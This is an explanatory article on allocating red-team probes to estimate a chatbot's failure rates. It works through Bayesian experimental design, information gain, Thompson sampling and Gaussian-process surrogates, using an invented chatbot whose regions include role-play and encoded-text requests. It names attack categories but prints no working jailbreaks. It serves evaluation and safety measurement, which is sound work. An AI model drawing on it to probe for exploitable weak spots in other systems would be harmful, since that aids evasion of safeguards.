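# Choosing red-team probes to learn the most about a model's failure rates

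## What a probe reveals about a failure rate

Red teaming means deliberately provoking an AI system to find out how it misbehaves. Testers write prompts, or have another model write them, and see how the system responds. They used to look mostly for examples, such as a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to build a weapon, but now they often want numbers too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely report the share of attacks that succeed and use it to rank systems or to argue that a safety fix worked.

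Estimating a failure rate takes many prompts, and each one costs money. The team has to pay to run the model and then to have the response judged, and the run alone can be expensive if the system is an agent working through a long task. A team that can afford two thousand prompts has to choose which ones to run. One proposal borrows from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics in which the experimenter writes down a belief about an unknown quantity, predicts how much each possible observation would narrow that belief, and makes the observation expected to narrow it most. Here the unknown quantity is how often the model fails.

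A *probe* is one test prompt or scripted conversation that the team sends to the model. A *judge*, either a person or an automatic classifier, then decides whether the model's response counts as a failure.

### What a failure rate belongs to

A single run of a probe yields one verdict, which could have been different because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt may get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns each prompt a probability of producing the behaviour under study, and estimates it by running the prompt repeatedly. In a single run on 27 web-research questions, an OpenAI model appeared able to handle 17. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions that it answers correctly more than nine times in ten was 6.

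The quantity to estimate is a *failure rate*, the probability that a stated judge counts a response as a failure when prompts come from a stated distribution. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate depends on the model and on how the testers elicit responses, how they score them, which threats they have in mind and how they sample. A change in any of these testing choices alters the rate, even if the model stays the same.

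The choice of prompts can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of responses on a benchmark of difficult conversations, but in only 0.07% in a simulation of ordinary traffic. For the simulation, OpenAI took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a new final reply to each. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studies this method because most pre-release evaluations give little evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur in use. Differences between the graders may explain some of the seventy-fold gap, but most of it presumably comes from the prompts, since OpenAI built the benchmark around cases that its existing models were handling badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System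 Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic, and adds that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because graders and datasets change.

A measured failure rate also depends on the sampling settings and the number of tries. *Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of words is. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at a range of temperatures and related settings. The chance that any single response was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. With enough retries, even a rare failure becomes likely. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of failing at least once in 392 tries. The calculations below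 all use the rate per response, not the rate per prompt with retries.

The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. Judges make mistakes, and a strict judge who flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate than a lenient one. Testers must also first decide what counts as a failure. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in their category of forbidden political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category, they found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

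Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such problems that an evaluation score is an inference, not a direct measurement, and that evaluators should state the assumptions behind it. That seems right for failure rates too. In practice, it means fixing the model, the distribution of prompts, the sampling settings and the judge before sending the first probe.

### Regions and their weights

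A single failure rate for all prompts hides differences between kinds of prompts, so testers divide the prompts into *regions* (statisticians call them strata), such as a language, a topic or a style of request. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, did this for image and text classifiers. They split the inputs into groups that do not overlap, estimated a separate accuracy for each, and tested a group by drawing an input from it at random.

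The random draw is important because some prompts in a region are harder for the model than others, and responses to any one prompt differ from run to run. A team that sends the same encoded message fifty times will learn a good deal about that message but very little about encoded text in general. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy across that population need wider margins of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it.

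Each region also has a *usage weight*, the share of real or assumed use that falls in it. A company can estimate the weights from its own traffic; outside testers will mostly have to assume them. Multiplying each region's failure rate by its weight and adding up the results gives the *aggregate failure rate*:

aggregate rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ, where the weights w add up to 1.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum to combine failure probabilities from separate domains into one figure for the whole model.

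### Belief as a tally of failures and passes

Before sending any probes, the team has some opinion about each region's failure rate. Bayesian statisticians write this opinion as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the *prior*. Combining the prior with the probe results gives a new distribution, the *posterior*.

The Beta distribution is the convenient choice for pass-or-fail results. Its two parameters, a and b, can be read as the number of failures and passes in an imaginary earlier test. Its mean is a/(a + b), so Beta(2,8) represents two failures in ten imaginary tries and has a mean of 20%.

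If the team sends n probes and the model fails r of them, updating adds r to a and n − r to b, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). This works because the Beta density for a failure rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and the probability of seeing r failures and n − r passes is proportional to θ^r × (1−θ)^(n−r). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents.

If a team starts with a Beta(2,8) prior and three of ten probes fail, the failures raise the first count from 2 to 5 and the seven passes raise the second from 8 to 15. The posterior is Beta(5,15), so its mean is 5/20, or 25%. This is halfway between the 20% the team expected and the 30% it saw, because the prior carries as much weight as ten probes. The team is also a little surer, as the standard deviation of its belief falls from about 12 percentage points to about 9.

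The sum a + b therefore determines how much evidence it takes to change the estimate. Given the same ten results, a team that started from Beta(1,99) would end at Beta(4,106), with a mean of 3.6%, while a team that started from Beta(1,1) would end at Beta(4,8), with a mean of 33%. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses the same update to predict whether work that an agent starts early will be useful. Its rule of thumb is that a prior worth 100 observations takes about 100 real ones to move materially, and it uses a prior worth two. With a prior worth zero observations, a single bad result on the first trial would drive the estimated success rate to zero.

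When Ji and colleagues have no particular belief about a group, they set both counts to 1. This prior, Beta(1,1), treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. A prior can also include earlier evidence about the model's performance, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) points out. Old test results for the same region are an obvious candidate. It is less obvious that results from one region should count as evidence about another, though a team short of data may be tempted to use them that way.

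### A chatbot with four regions

The calculations from here on are for an invented chatbot. Its use falls into four regions. Region C consists of requests to play a character, and region D consists of requests written in a cipher or another encoding. The judge, the sampling settings and the method of drawing prompts within each region stay fixed, and for now we assume the judge makes no mistakes.

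| Region | Usage weight | Prior | Mean of prior | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary requests | 0.90 | Beta(1,99) | 1% | 1% |
| B: requests in less common languages | 0.06 | Beta(1,99), copied from A | 1% | 20% |
| C: role-play | 0.03 | Beta(2,8) | 20% | 20% |
| D: encoded text | 0.01 | Beta(1,1) | 50% | 50% |

The red team knows everything in the table except the last column. Going by the means of its priors, it believes that the aggregate failure rate is

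0.90 × 1% + 0.06 × 1% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.06%.

The true figure is

0.90 × 1% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.01 × 50% = 3.20%.

All of the difference comes from region B, where the team had no results of its own and borrowed the prior for ordinary requests. Speakers of those languages would be the first people affected by this error. The prior for D has the right mean only by luck. The team knows nothing about encoded text, so it used a flat distribution, which averages 50%.

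The weights change which regions look important. In ordinary use, about 3,200 of every 100,000 responses will be failures: 900 from A, 1,200 from B, 600 from C and 500 from D. Region A has by far the lowest failure rate but produces more failures than C or D because nearly all requests fall there. If the team sent equal numbers of probes to the four regions and reported the raw share of failures, the result would average 22.75%, about seven times the true aggregate rate.

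### Uncertainty in bits

To choose the most informative probes, the team needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual measure is *entropy*, which for an event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Someone who bets on heads will usually be right, so they learn less by watching the toss. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

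The same formula works for beliefs about a failure rate. Suppose a more cautious team has narrowed the rate in region B to two equally likely possibilities, 1% and 20%. The entropy is 1 bit, as with the fair coin. If the team sends one probe and the response is a failure, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 20% rate from one half to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), about 95%, and the entropy drops to 0.28 bits. If the response passes, the probability of the 20% rate falls only to 45%, and the entropy to 0.99 bits.

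The team cannot know which result the probe will give, but it can average over the possibilities. It expects a failure with probability 10.5%, midway between 1% and 20%, so the average entropy after the probe is 0.105 × 0.28 + 0.895 × 0.99, or about 0.92 bits. The probe should reduce the team's uncertainty by about 0.08 bits on average. This average fall in the entropy of a chosen unknown is the probe's *expected information gain*.

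A Beta distribution covers a continuum of possible rates, so an integral replaces the sum. The flat Beta(1,1) then has an entropy of 0 and every other Beta distribution has a negative entropy, so only differences between entropies have a useful meaning.

### Choosing the next probe

A *surrogate model* is a statistical model that predicts the results of probes before anyone runs them, using little compute. For the invented chatbot, it is just the four Beta distributions, which the team updates after each verdict.

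An *acquisition rule* is a formula that scores each candidate probe using those predictions, and the team runs the probe with the highest score. Kher and colleagues call their rule a "reward" and score each prompt by how much one more response to it should reduce the variance of the summary figure they want to report.

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about how to use the budget. One position is that the team should pick each probe for its expected information gain about the failure rates. Another is that it should search for failures unlike those it has already found. This fits the use of red teaming that Chouldechova and colleagues describe as a kind of "existence proof", which produces examples of failures and doesn't try to count them. The third is that the team should draw prompts at random with known probabilities, as OpenAI did when it sampled past conversations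 uniformly, and estimate the rates from the results.

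## The case for choosing probes by expected information gain

The idea of scoring an experiment by its expected information gain goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley took entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and measured the information in an experiment by how much entropy falls from prior to posterior. He had in mind experiments run to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. A red team is in much the same position when it must report failure rates without knowing what its readers will do with them.

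A later argument gave the measure a basis in decision theory as well. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, recounts that Bernardo proposed in 1979 to treat reporting a belief as a decision that earns a score once the truth is known. Honest reports should earn the best expected score, and the score should depend only on the probability the report gave to the true value. These requirements lead to a logarithmic score, and the experiment that most improves the expected logarithmic score also most reduces expected entropy.

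The main argument people make for the method today is that it is consistent. The most common classical designs aim to make an estimate precise, but the formula for its precision usually depends on the true values of the unknowns. In red teaming, the best way to divide probes between regions depends on the failure rates, which the team is trying to find out. The team could plug in a guess, but then the plan wouldn't account for the uncertainty in that guess. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the Bayesian approach avoids this problem because it averages over everything the experimenter considers possible and uses the same beliefs to choose an observation and to learn from it. They also concede that the method works only as well as its statistical model, and that simpler rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate one.

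For a long time, the calculations required too much computing power for most practical problems. They are easy for the invented chatbot, because a verdict has only two values and each of the four regions has its own Beta distribution.

### Two formulas for the same gain

Write θ for the unknown failure rate, x for a candidate probe and y for its verdict. In symbols, the expected information gain is

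gain(x) = H(θ) − H(θ | y),

where H(θ) is the entropy of the team's present belief, and H(θ | y) is the average entropy of its belief after the verdict.

The second formula comes from looking at the rate and the verdict together. Their joint uncertainty is the same whichever of them the team imagines learning first:

H(θ) + H(y | θ) = H(y) + H(θ | y).

Moving two terms across gives

gain(x) = H(y) − H(y | θ).

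The first term, H(y), is the *predictive entropy*, which measures how unsure the team is about the verdict. The second is the *expected conditional entropy*, which measures how unsure the team would still be, on average, if it knew the true failure rate. The difference is the part of the uncertainty about the verdict that comes from not knowing the rate.

For the cautious team that thought region B's rate was either 1% or 20%, the first formula gave a gain of about 0.08 bits. The second formula starts with the entropy of the verdict, which is 0.485 bits given the team's 10.5% chance of seeing a failure. That entropy would be 0.081 bits if the team knew the rate was 1%, and 0.722 bits if it knew the rate was 20%. These average 0.401 bits, and 0.485 − 0.401 is again about 0.08.

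The second formula is usually more convenient because it doesn't require working out any posteriors. For a Beta(a, b) prior with mean p and total count n = a + b, the predictive entropy is the coin formula applied to p. When the counts are whole numbers, the expected conditional entropy is

[h(n) − p·h(a) − (1−p)·h(b)] / ln 2 bits, where h(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

For region D, with its flat Beta(1,1) prior, this is (1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/0.693, or 0.72 bits. The predictive entropy is 1 bit, so the gain is 0.28 bits. The same calculation for the other regions gives:

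| Region | Prior | Predictive entropy | Expected conditional entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary requests | Beta(1,99) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| B: less common languages | Beta(1,99) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| C: role-play | Beta(2,8) | 0.722 | 0.656 | 0.066 |
| D: encoded text | Beta(1,1) | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |

The team can therefore expect a first probe in D to reveal roughly four times as much about D's failure rate as a first probe in C would about C's, and over forty times as much as a probe in A or B would about theirs.

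### Why the least predictable response may teach little

Skipping the second term and sending the probe whose result is hardest to guess would produce the same ranking in the table above, but this shortcut stops working once the team has some data.

Suppose the team has already sent 998 probes to region D and half of them failed, so its belief about the failure rate is Beta(500,500). The next response is as unpredictable as a coin toss, with a predictive entropy of 1 bit. But the team already knows that the failure rate is close to 50%, and one more response will hardly change that belief, so the expected gain is only 0.0007 bits. A first probe in region A, which the team is 99% sure will pass, has an expected gain about eight times as large.

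Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, illustrates the same mistake with a system that asks people questions to recommend films. A person's favourite ice cream is hard to predict, so the answer has high predictive entropy, but it gives no information about their taste in films.

Huan and colleagues note that the shortcut of maximising predictive entropy picks the right experiment when the random noise in an observation is the same for every design, because the second term is then a constant. A thermometer that is equally accurate everywhere could meet this condition, but pass-or-fail verdicts don't, because their randomness depends on the failure rate. Verdicts from a region with a 50% failure rate will always be noisy, however much the team learns.

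### The first choices when every rate matters

Suppose the team wants to know all four regional rates and values a bit of information about each equally. Because the regions have independent priors, a probe in one gives no information about the others, so the team can use the gains in the table directly as scores.

The first probe goes to D. A failure changes the team's belief about D to Beta(2,1), and a pass changes it to Beta(1,2). In both cases, the next probe in D has an expected gain of 0.20 bits, still far above C's 0.066, so D gets the second probe too. If failures and passes alternate, D's expected gain falls to 0.069 bits after eight probes and 0.063 after nine, so the tenth probe goes to C.

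C and D then share the probes. If the results match the prior means, D receives about 116 and C about 108 before either region's score falls to the level of A and B. The first 224 or so probes would all go to regions that make up 4% of the chatbot's use.

Once a region has a fair number of both failures and passes, the gain from another probe is roughly 0.72/n bits, where n is the region's total count. This gain depends very little on the failure rate and not at all on the usage weight. With a large budget, the rule will therefore give the four regions similar total counts. That seems sensible for a developer who wants to find out which parts of the model need work, but it is a poor way to find out how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

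### Making the aggregate rate the target

Information gain can account for usage, but the team chose a target in which usage plays no part. An experimenter can define the gain for almost any quantity, and Huan and colleagues show how much the choice can matter by simulating a substance that spreads from an unknown source. The best place to put a sensor for locating the source differs markedly from the best place for predicting the substance's later concentration at a particular spot.

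In *Action-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) argue against the usual practice in their field of relying on generic measures such as entropy, which ignore that some information is more useful than other information for a given task. They think designers should start from the loss they will suffer if they act on a wrong answer. They also prove that each measure of uncertainty corresponds to some loss and each loss to some measure of uncertainty, so the two approaches cover the same cases. For example, entropy corresponds to the logarithmic loss on a full probability distribution, and variance to the squared error of a single best estimate.

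Variance is more convenient than entropy for the aggregate failure rate, because the entropy of a weighted sum of Beta-distributed rates has no simple formula. The two measures will often lead to the same choice of probe. If the belief about the aggregate is close to a bell curve, its entropy depends only on its variance, so the probe that reduces one most will also reduce the other most.

Suppose the team's belief about a region's failure rate has mean p and total count n. After a failure, the mean becomes (np + 1)/(n + 1), and after a pass it becomes np/(n + 1). These two values are 1/(n + 1) apart, and the team expects the higher one with probability p, so the variance of the new mean is p(1−p)/(n+1)². This is also the expected fall in the variance of the failure rate from one probe, because the variance of a belief falls on average by exactly the variance of its new mean.

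The aggregate contains the regional rate multiplied by its usage weight w, and multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w². The score of a probe is therefore

w² × p(1−p) / (n+1)².

For the first probe in each region, this gives:

| Region | Calculation | Expected fall in the aggregate's variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90² × 0.0099 / 101² | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 0.06² × 0.0099 / 101² | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
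| C | 0.03² × 0.16 / 11² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 0.01² × 0.25 / 3² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

D still comes first, despite making up only 1% of use, because the team knows so little about it. But its lead over A has shrunk from a factor of more than forty to about 3.5, and it disappears quickly. After one probe, D's score is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is still the highest, so D gets the second probe too. If one of those two probes fails and the other passes, D's score drops to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the third probe goes to C. If C passes, D gets the fourth. If D fails that one, C gets the fifth, and if C passes again, A gets the sixth.

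Most of the later probes go to A too. A starts with a count of 100, so each extra pass lowers its score only slightly, while the scores of C and D fall fast. A failure in A would nearly double its score, because the team's estimated failure rate for A, which covers 90% of all use, would rise from 1% to 2%.

Here is how the first 224 probes would divide under each target, again assuming that the results match the means of the priors:

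| Region | Target: every regional rate | Target: the aggregate rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 184 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 108 | 27 |
| D | 116 | 13 |

The team's belief about the aggregate rate starts with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. The first allocation reduces this only to 0.90 points, while the second reduces it to 0.58. But the first allocation reduces the standard deviation for region D to 4.6 points, while the second leaves it at 12.5.

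A team that wants to choose the most informative probes has to specify what the information is about. If it leaves this at the default, it makes a large budget decision without noticing. With enough probes, the aggregate target leads to total counts proportional to w√(p(1−p)), known in survey statistics as Neyman allocation. Neither target allocates any probes to region B at this stage, because the prior that the team copied from A makes B look well understood.

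### Looking more than one probe ahead

Both allocations come from a *greedy* rule, which picks the best next probe as if it were the last. The rule can choose poorly when probes are valuable only in combination.

Suppose a team wants to know whether two versions of a model get the same verdict on a prompt. Each version either always fails on it or always passes, and the team considers the four combinations equally likely. Running the prompt on only one version leaves the chance of agreement at one half whatever the verdict, so the expected gain is zero. Running it on both settles the question and gains one bit. A greedy rule would rank any other probe with a gain above zero ahead of either single run, so it might never run the prompt on either version.

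A team could instead plan all its probes in advance. Huan and colleagues point out that this lets the team choose probes that complement each other, but prevents it from reacting to results. Look-ahead methods try to keep both advantages. They search for a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next probe based on everything observed so far, that yields the highest total gain over the whole budget. One such method, deep adaptive design, trains a neural network on simulated experiments before the real one begins. Rainforth and colleagues report that it has found better designs than greedy methods, partly because it plans ahead and partly because it avoids errors from approximate belief updates.

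The Gittins index is a simpler form of look-ahead. It gives each option a single number that reflects the value of the next observation of that option and of later ones. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) applies it to evaluations in which some configurations cost more to run than others.

Look-ahead would probably not help much for the four-region chatbot, because results from one region give no information about the others, the updates are exact, and repeated probes in the same region yield less and less information on average.

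Greedy choice is also practical because the team doesn't need to know in advance how many probes it can run.

### Thompson sampling and the test on classifiers

Many adaptive evaluations choose probes by *Thompson sampling*. At each step, the team draws one possible failure rate for each region from its current belief, treats these as the true rates, and probes the region that would then be most rewarding. It then uses the verdict to update its belief about that region. A region that the team knows little about can produce an extreme draw, so the team sometimes probes it even if its average looks unpromising.

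What counts as rewarding depends on the task. If the chatbot's team wanted to find the region with the highest failure rate, it would probe whichever region had the highest draw. At the start, it would probe D about four times in five and C nearly all the rest of the time.

Ji and colleagues ran an early test of this approach on image and text classifiers. They grouped inputs by predicted class and compared three methods on five datasets, averaging most results over 1,000 runs. The first method drew inputs at random and used a prior that favoured no particular accuracy. The second also drew at random, but based its prior on the classifier's own confidence and gave that prior the weight of two observations. The third used the same prior as the second and chose groups by Thompson sampling.

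To estimate each group's accuracy, they used a reward equal to the fall in variance multiplied by w, the group's share of the data. They used w rather than w² because they wanted good estimates for all the groups, with larger groups counting for more, rather than one aggregate figure. Estimating all the groups this way is a third possible target. For the chatbot, a first probe in D would score about 300 times as high as one in A under this reward.

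The benefit of choosing adaptively depended heavily on the task. CIFAR-100 is a set of images in 100 classes. With an average of two labels per class, the typical error in the estimated accuracies was 30.7 percentage points with the uninformed prior and 15.0 with the informed one. Adding Thompson sampling to the informed prior left the error at 15.3. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Thompson sampling cut the error from 5.1 points to 3.4, but Ji and colleagues describe its gains on this task as typically small. Most of the improvement came from the informed prior, which a team could also use with random sampling.

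The gains were much larger for finding the least accurate class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random sampling with the informed prior needed labels for 94.7% of the test set, and Thompson sampling needed 9.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 83.4% and 24.9%. The exception was DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, where Thompson sampling needed somewhat more labels than random sampling.

More recent work on language models partly fits this pattern. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) used Thompson sampling for another search task, finding damaging failures in AI agents. In 50 trials, it found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester who knew the outcomes in advance could have found, compared with 24.9% when the trials were spread evenly. Kher and colleagues were instead estimating a summary figure. On all but one of their datasets, choosing prompts adaptively reduced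 the estimate's variance faster than cycling through them in order. The greedy rule did slightly better than Thompson sampling, which suggests that the extra randomness doesn't always help.

For a red team, this means the evidence for choosing probes adaptively is strongest when the aim is to find the worst region. There is weaker evidence that it greatly improves estimates of a set of failure rates, at least compared with random sampling that uses an equally good prior.

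### When a language model supplies the probabilities

Beta distributions require the team to sort its prompts into regions first. A language model could instead predict how the tested model will respond to any prompt. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute expected information gain from such predictions. The paper doesn't apply the method to red teaming. It mainly tests it on the game of 20 Questions, in which one language model has to guess the animal, celebrity or thing that another is answering questions about.

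At each turn, the questioning model lists possible answers to the puzzle. The method discards any that conflict with the replies so far and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions. For each question and each remaining answer, the method takes the model's probability for each reply. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the predictive entropy, and the average of the separate entropies is the expected conditional entropy. The method selects the question with the largest predictive entropy minus expected conditional entropy.

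Suppose four celebrities remain. If the model gives a 95% chance of "yes" for two of them and 5% for the other two, the overall chance of "yes" is 50%, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The entropy for each celebrity is only 0.29 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits. If the model instead gives 50% for all four, the predictive entropy and the conditional entropy are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The reply would be hard to predict even if the questioner knew who the celebrity was.

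The experiments tested six language models, all now old, on three sets of 100 puzzles. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o on the celebrity puzzles, direct prompting succeeded 45% of the time, choosing questions by predictive entropy alone 64%, and choosing them by the full expected information gain 86%. Calculating the gain was evidently better than asking the model to judge it, since GPT-4o succeeded only 50% of the time when shown the same candidate questions and asked to pick the most informative one.

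The method also depended on filtering the model's guesses against earlier replies. When Choudhury and colleagues skipped this step, GPT-4o's success rate on the animal puzzles fell from 93% to 25%. Unfiltered guesses also tend to cluster on a few answers. In an example from Rainforth's slides, a model was told only that the person was famous for contributions to the arts and not to science. It produced just six different names in 200 attempts, and 93 of the 200 were Vincent van Gogh.

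To use the method for red teaming, a team would replace the celebrities with descriptions of how the tested model might behave, such as "refuses harmful requests in English but often complies when they are in a cipher". A language model would then estimate how likely a model fitting each description is to fail on each candidate probe. Each probe would probably yield less information than a question in the game, because most sensible questions about a known celebrity have a definite answer, whereas a model with a 20% failure rate remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the rate.

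## Letting one probe inform about similar prompts

The four Beta distributions for the invented chatbot share evidence crudely. A verdict on a Welsh prompt counts fully as evidence about every other prompt in region B and not at all about the other regions. A model that explains how to make a weapon when asked in Welsh will probably do the same in Irish, but it may handle Welsh requests for recipes well.

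A more flexible surrogate model can set how much a verdict on one prompt changes the prediction for each other prompt. The most common choice is a Gaussian process.

### A Gaussian process over prompts

The team first needs a way to measure how similar two prompts are. An *embedding model* turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. These numbers act as the coordinates of a point, and prompts with similar meanings get points that are close together.

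A *Gaussian process* describes the team's beliefs about the failure rates of all these prompts at once. The belief about each prompt is a bell curve. The *mean function*, m(x), gives the failure rate that the team expects for prompt x. The *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the rates of two prompts. The higher it is, the more a surprise about one prompt changes the prediction for the other. A common kernel is

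k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the belief about a single prompt and d is the distance between the two prompts. The *length scale*, ℓ, controls how quickly the covariance fades as prompts get further apart.

Suppose prompt 1 is a request for weapon instructions in Welsh and prompt 2 is the same request in Irish. The team expects a failure rate of 20% for each, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so the variance s² is 0.04. If the prompts are about three-quarters of a length scale apart, their covariance is 0.03.

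The team now probes prompt 1 and records the verdict y as 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass. A verdict with a 20% chance of failure has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Uncertainty about the failure rate accounts for 0.04 of this. The other 0.12 is noise, written σ², which would remain even if the team knew the rate. The updated belief about any prompt x is then

new mean = m(x) + [k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)] × (y − m(x₁)),

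new variance = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

For prompt 2, the fraction in the first formula is 0.03/0.16, or 0.1875. A failure on prompt 1 is 0.8 above the expected value, so it raises the prediction for prompt 2 by 0.1875 × 0.8, or 15 percentage points. A pass is 0.2 below the expected value, so it lowers the prediction by about 4 points. The table gives each mean with its standard deviation. It also includes prompt 3, a role-play request too far from the other two to have any covariance with them.

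| Prompt | Before | After a failure on prompt 1 | After a pass on prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Welsh | 20% ± 20 | 40% ± 17 | 15% ± 17 |
| 2: Irish | 20% ± 20 | 35% ± 19 | 16% ± 19 |
| 3: role-play | 20% ± 20 | 20% ± 20 | 20% ± 20 |

The team has learned something about prompt 2 without running it. With more probes, the same formulas apply in matrix form.

Bell curves are an awkward fit for failure rates. A curve with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 20 points puts about 16% of the probability below zero, even though a failure rate can't be negative. People accept this because the updates are exact and quick to compute.

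### How engineers choose simulations

Researchers in geostatistics and a few other fields began modelling unknown functions this way around 1960. Engineers, who often call the method kriging, later used it to learn more from computationally intensive simulations. One of their problems closely resembles the red team's. A product's dimensions and materials vary slightly from unit to unit, and the manufacturer wants to know how often this will make the product fail.

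The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate many random units and count the failures. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, calculate how long this would take for a product that fails 0.2% of the time. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 50,000 simulations, or 35 days at one minute each.

Bect and colleagues propose *stepwise uncertainty reduction*, which starts with a few simulations spread across the possible inputs and fits a Gaussian process to the outputs. A unit fails if its output, such as the stress on a part, crosses a threshold. The Gaussian process gives a probability of failure for each unit in a large random sample. If this probability is 3%, the best guess is that the unit is safe, and that guess has a 3% chance of being wrong. The chance of a wrong guess rises to 50%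 when the probability of failure is 50%.

The method then considers each unit it could simulate next. For each output the simulation might produce, it updates the Gaussian process and calculates how much doubt would remain across the whole sample. It runs the simulation that leaves the least doubt on average, then repeats the process with the new result. This is another greedy rule. Bect and colleagues wanted to minimise the expected squared error of the failure probability directly, but they found no practical way to compute it and used upper bounds instead.

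They tested the method on a standard problem with two inputs and a failure probability of about 0.4%. After 10 initial simulations, it needed an average of 36 more for the estimate to settle within 1% of the answer from a random sample of 30,000 units. In *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments*, Bernard and Leduc (2019) applied a similar method to a product from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Their results were compatible with a reference set of 1,000 simulations, but took far fewer simulations to get. *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments* (2016) gives the first proofs that two of the rules from Bect and colleagues converge on the right answer as simulations accumulate. Engineers are still extending the approach. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*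 (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian process to guide random sampling.

A red team shouldn't expect savings on this scale. The test problem had two inputs, whereas an embedding can have thousands of coordinates. The simulations were also deterministic, so one run settled the result for that input.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that a simulation returns a measurement, such as the stress on a part. When a part passes at 95% of the permitted stress, failures are probably nearby, so the method can search toward them before it has seen any. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A judge who graded severity on a scale would recover some of this information.

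### The aggregate failure rate as an integral

When there are too many possible prompts to list, the aggregate failure rate becomes an integral:

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx,

where f(x) is the failure rate of prompt x and p(x) is how often such prompts occur in use. *Bayesian quadrature* is a way of estimating integrals from a small number of evaluations. As Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015), in *Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature*, explain, it places a prior on the whole function f and updates it with the observed values, which yields a belief about the integral as well. If the prior is a Gaussian process, the belief about S is a bell curve.

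To estimate S, the team draws a large sample of prompts from p(x), without running them, and averages their predicted failure rates. The variance of this estimate is the average covariance over all pairs of prompts in the sample, including each prompt paired with itself. Common kinds of prompts appear more often in the sample, so both averages already account for usage.

The natural acquisition rule is to choose the probe that reduces the variance of S most. The reduction from probing x is

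[average covariance between x and every prompt in the sample]² / (k(x, x) + σ²).

Suppose the sample consists of the three prompts above. Prompt 1 has covariances of 0.04 with itself, 0.03 with prompt 2 and 0 with prompt 3, which average 0.0233. Probing it would reduce the variance of S by 0.0233²/0.16, or 0.0034. Prompt 3 has an average covariance of only 0.0133, so probing it would reduce the variance by 0.0011. The probe in Welsh gives three times the reduction because its result is also evidence about the request in Irish.

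Because the belief about S is a bell curve, this rule also maximises expected information gain about the aggregate. Here the expected gain is 0.13 bits for prompt 1 and 0.04 bits for prompt 3.

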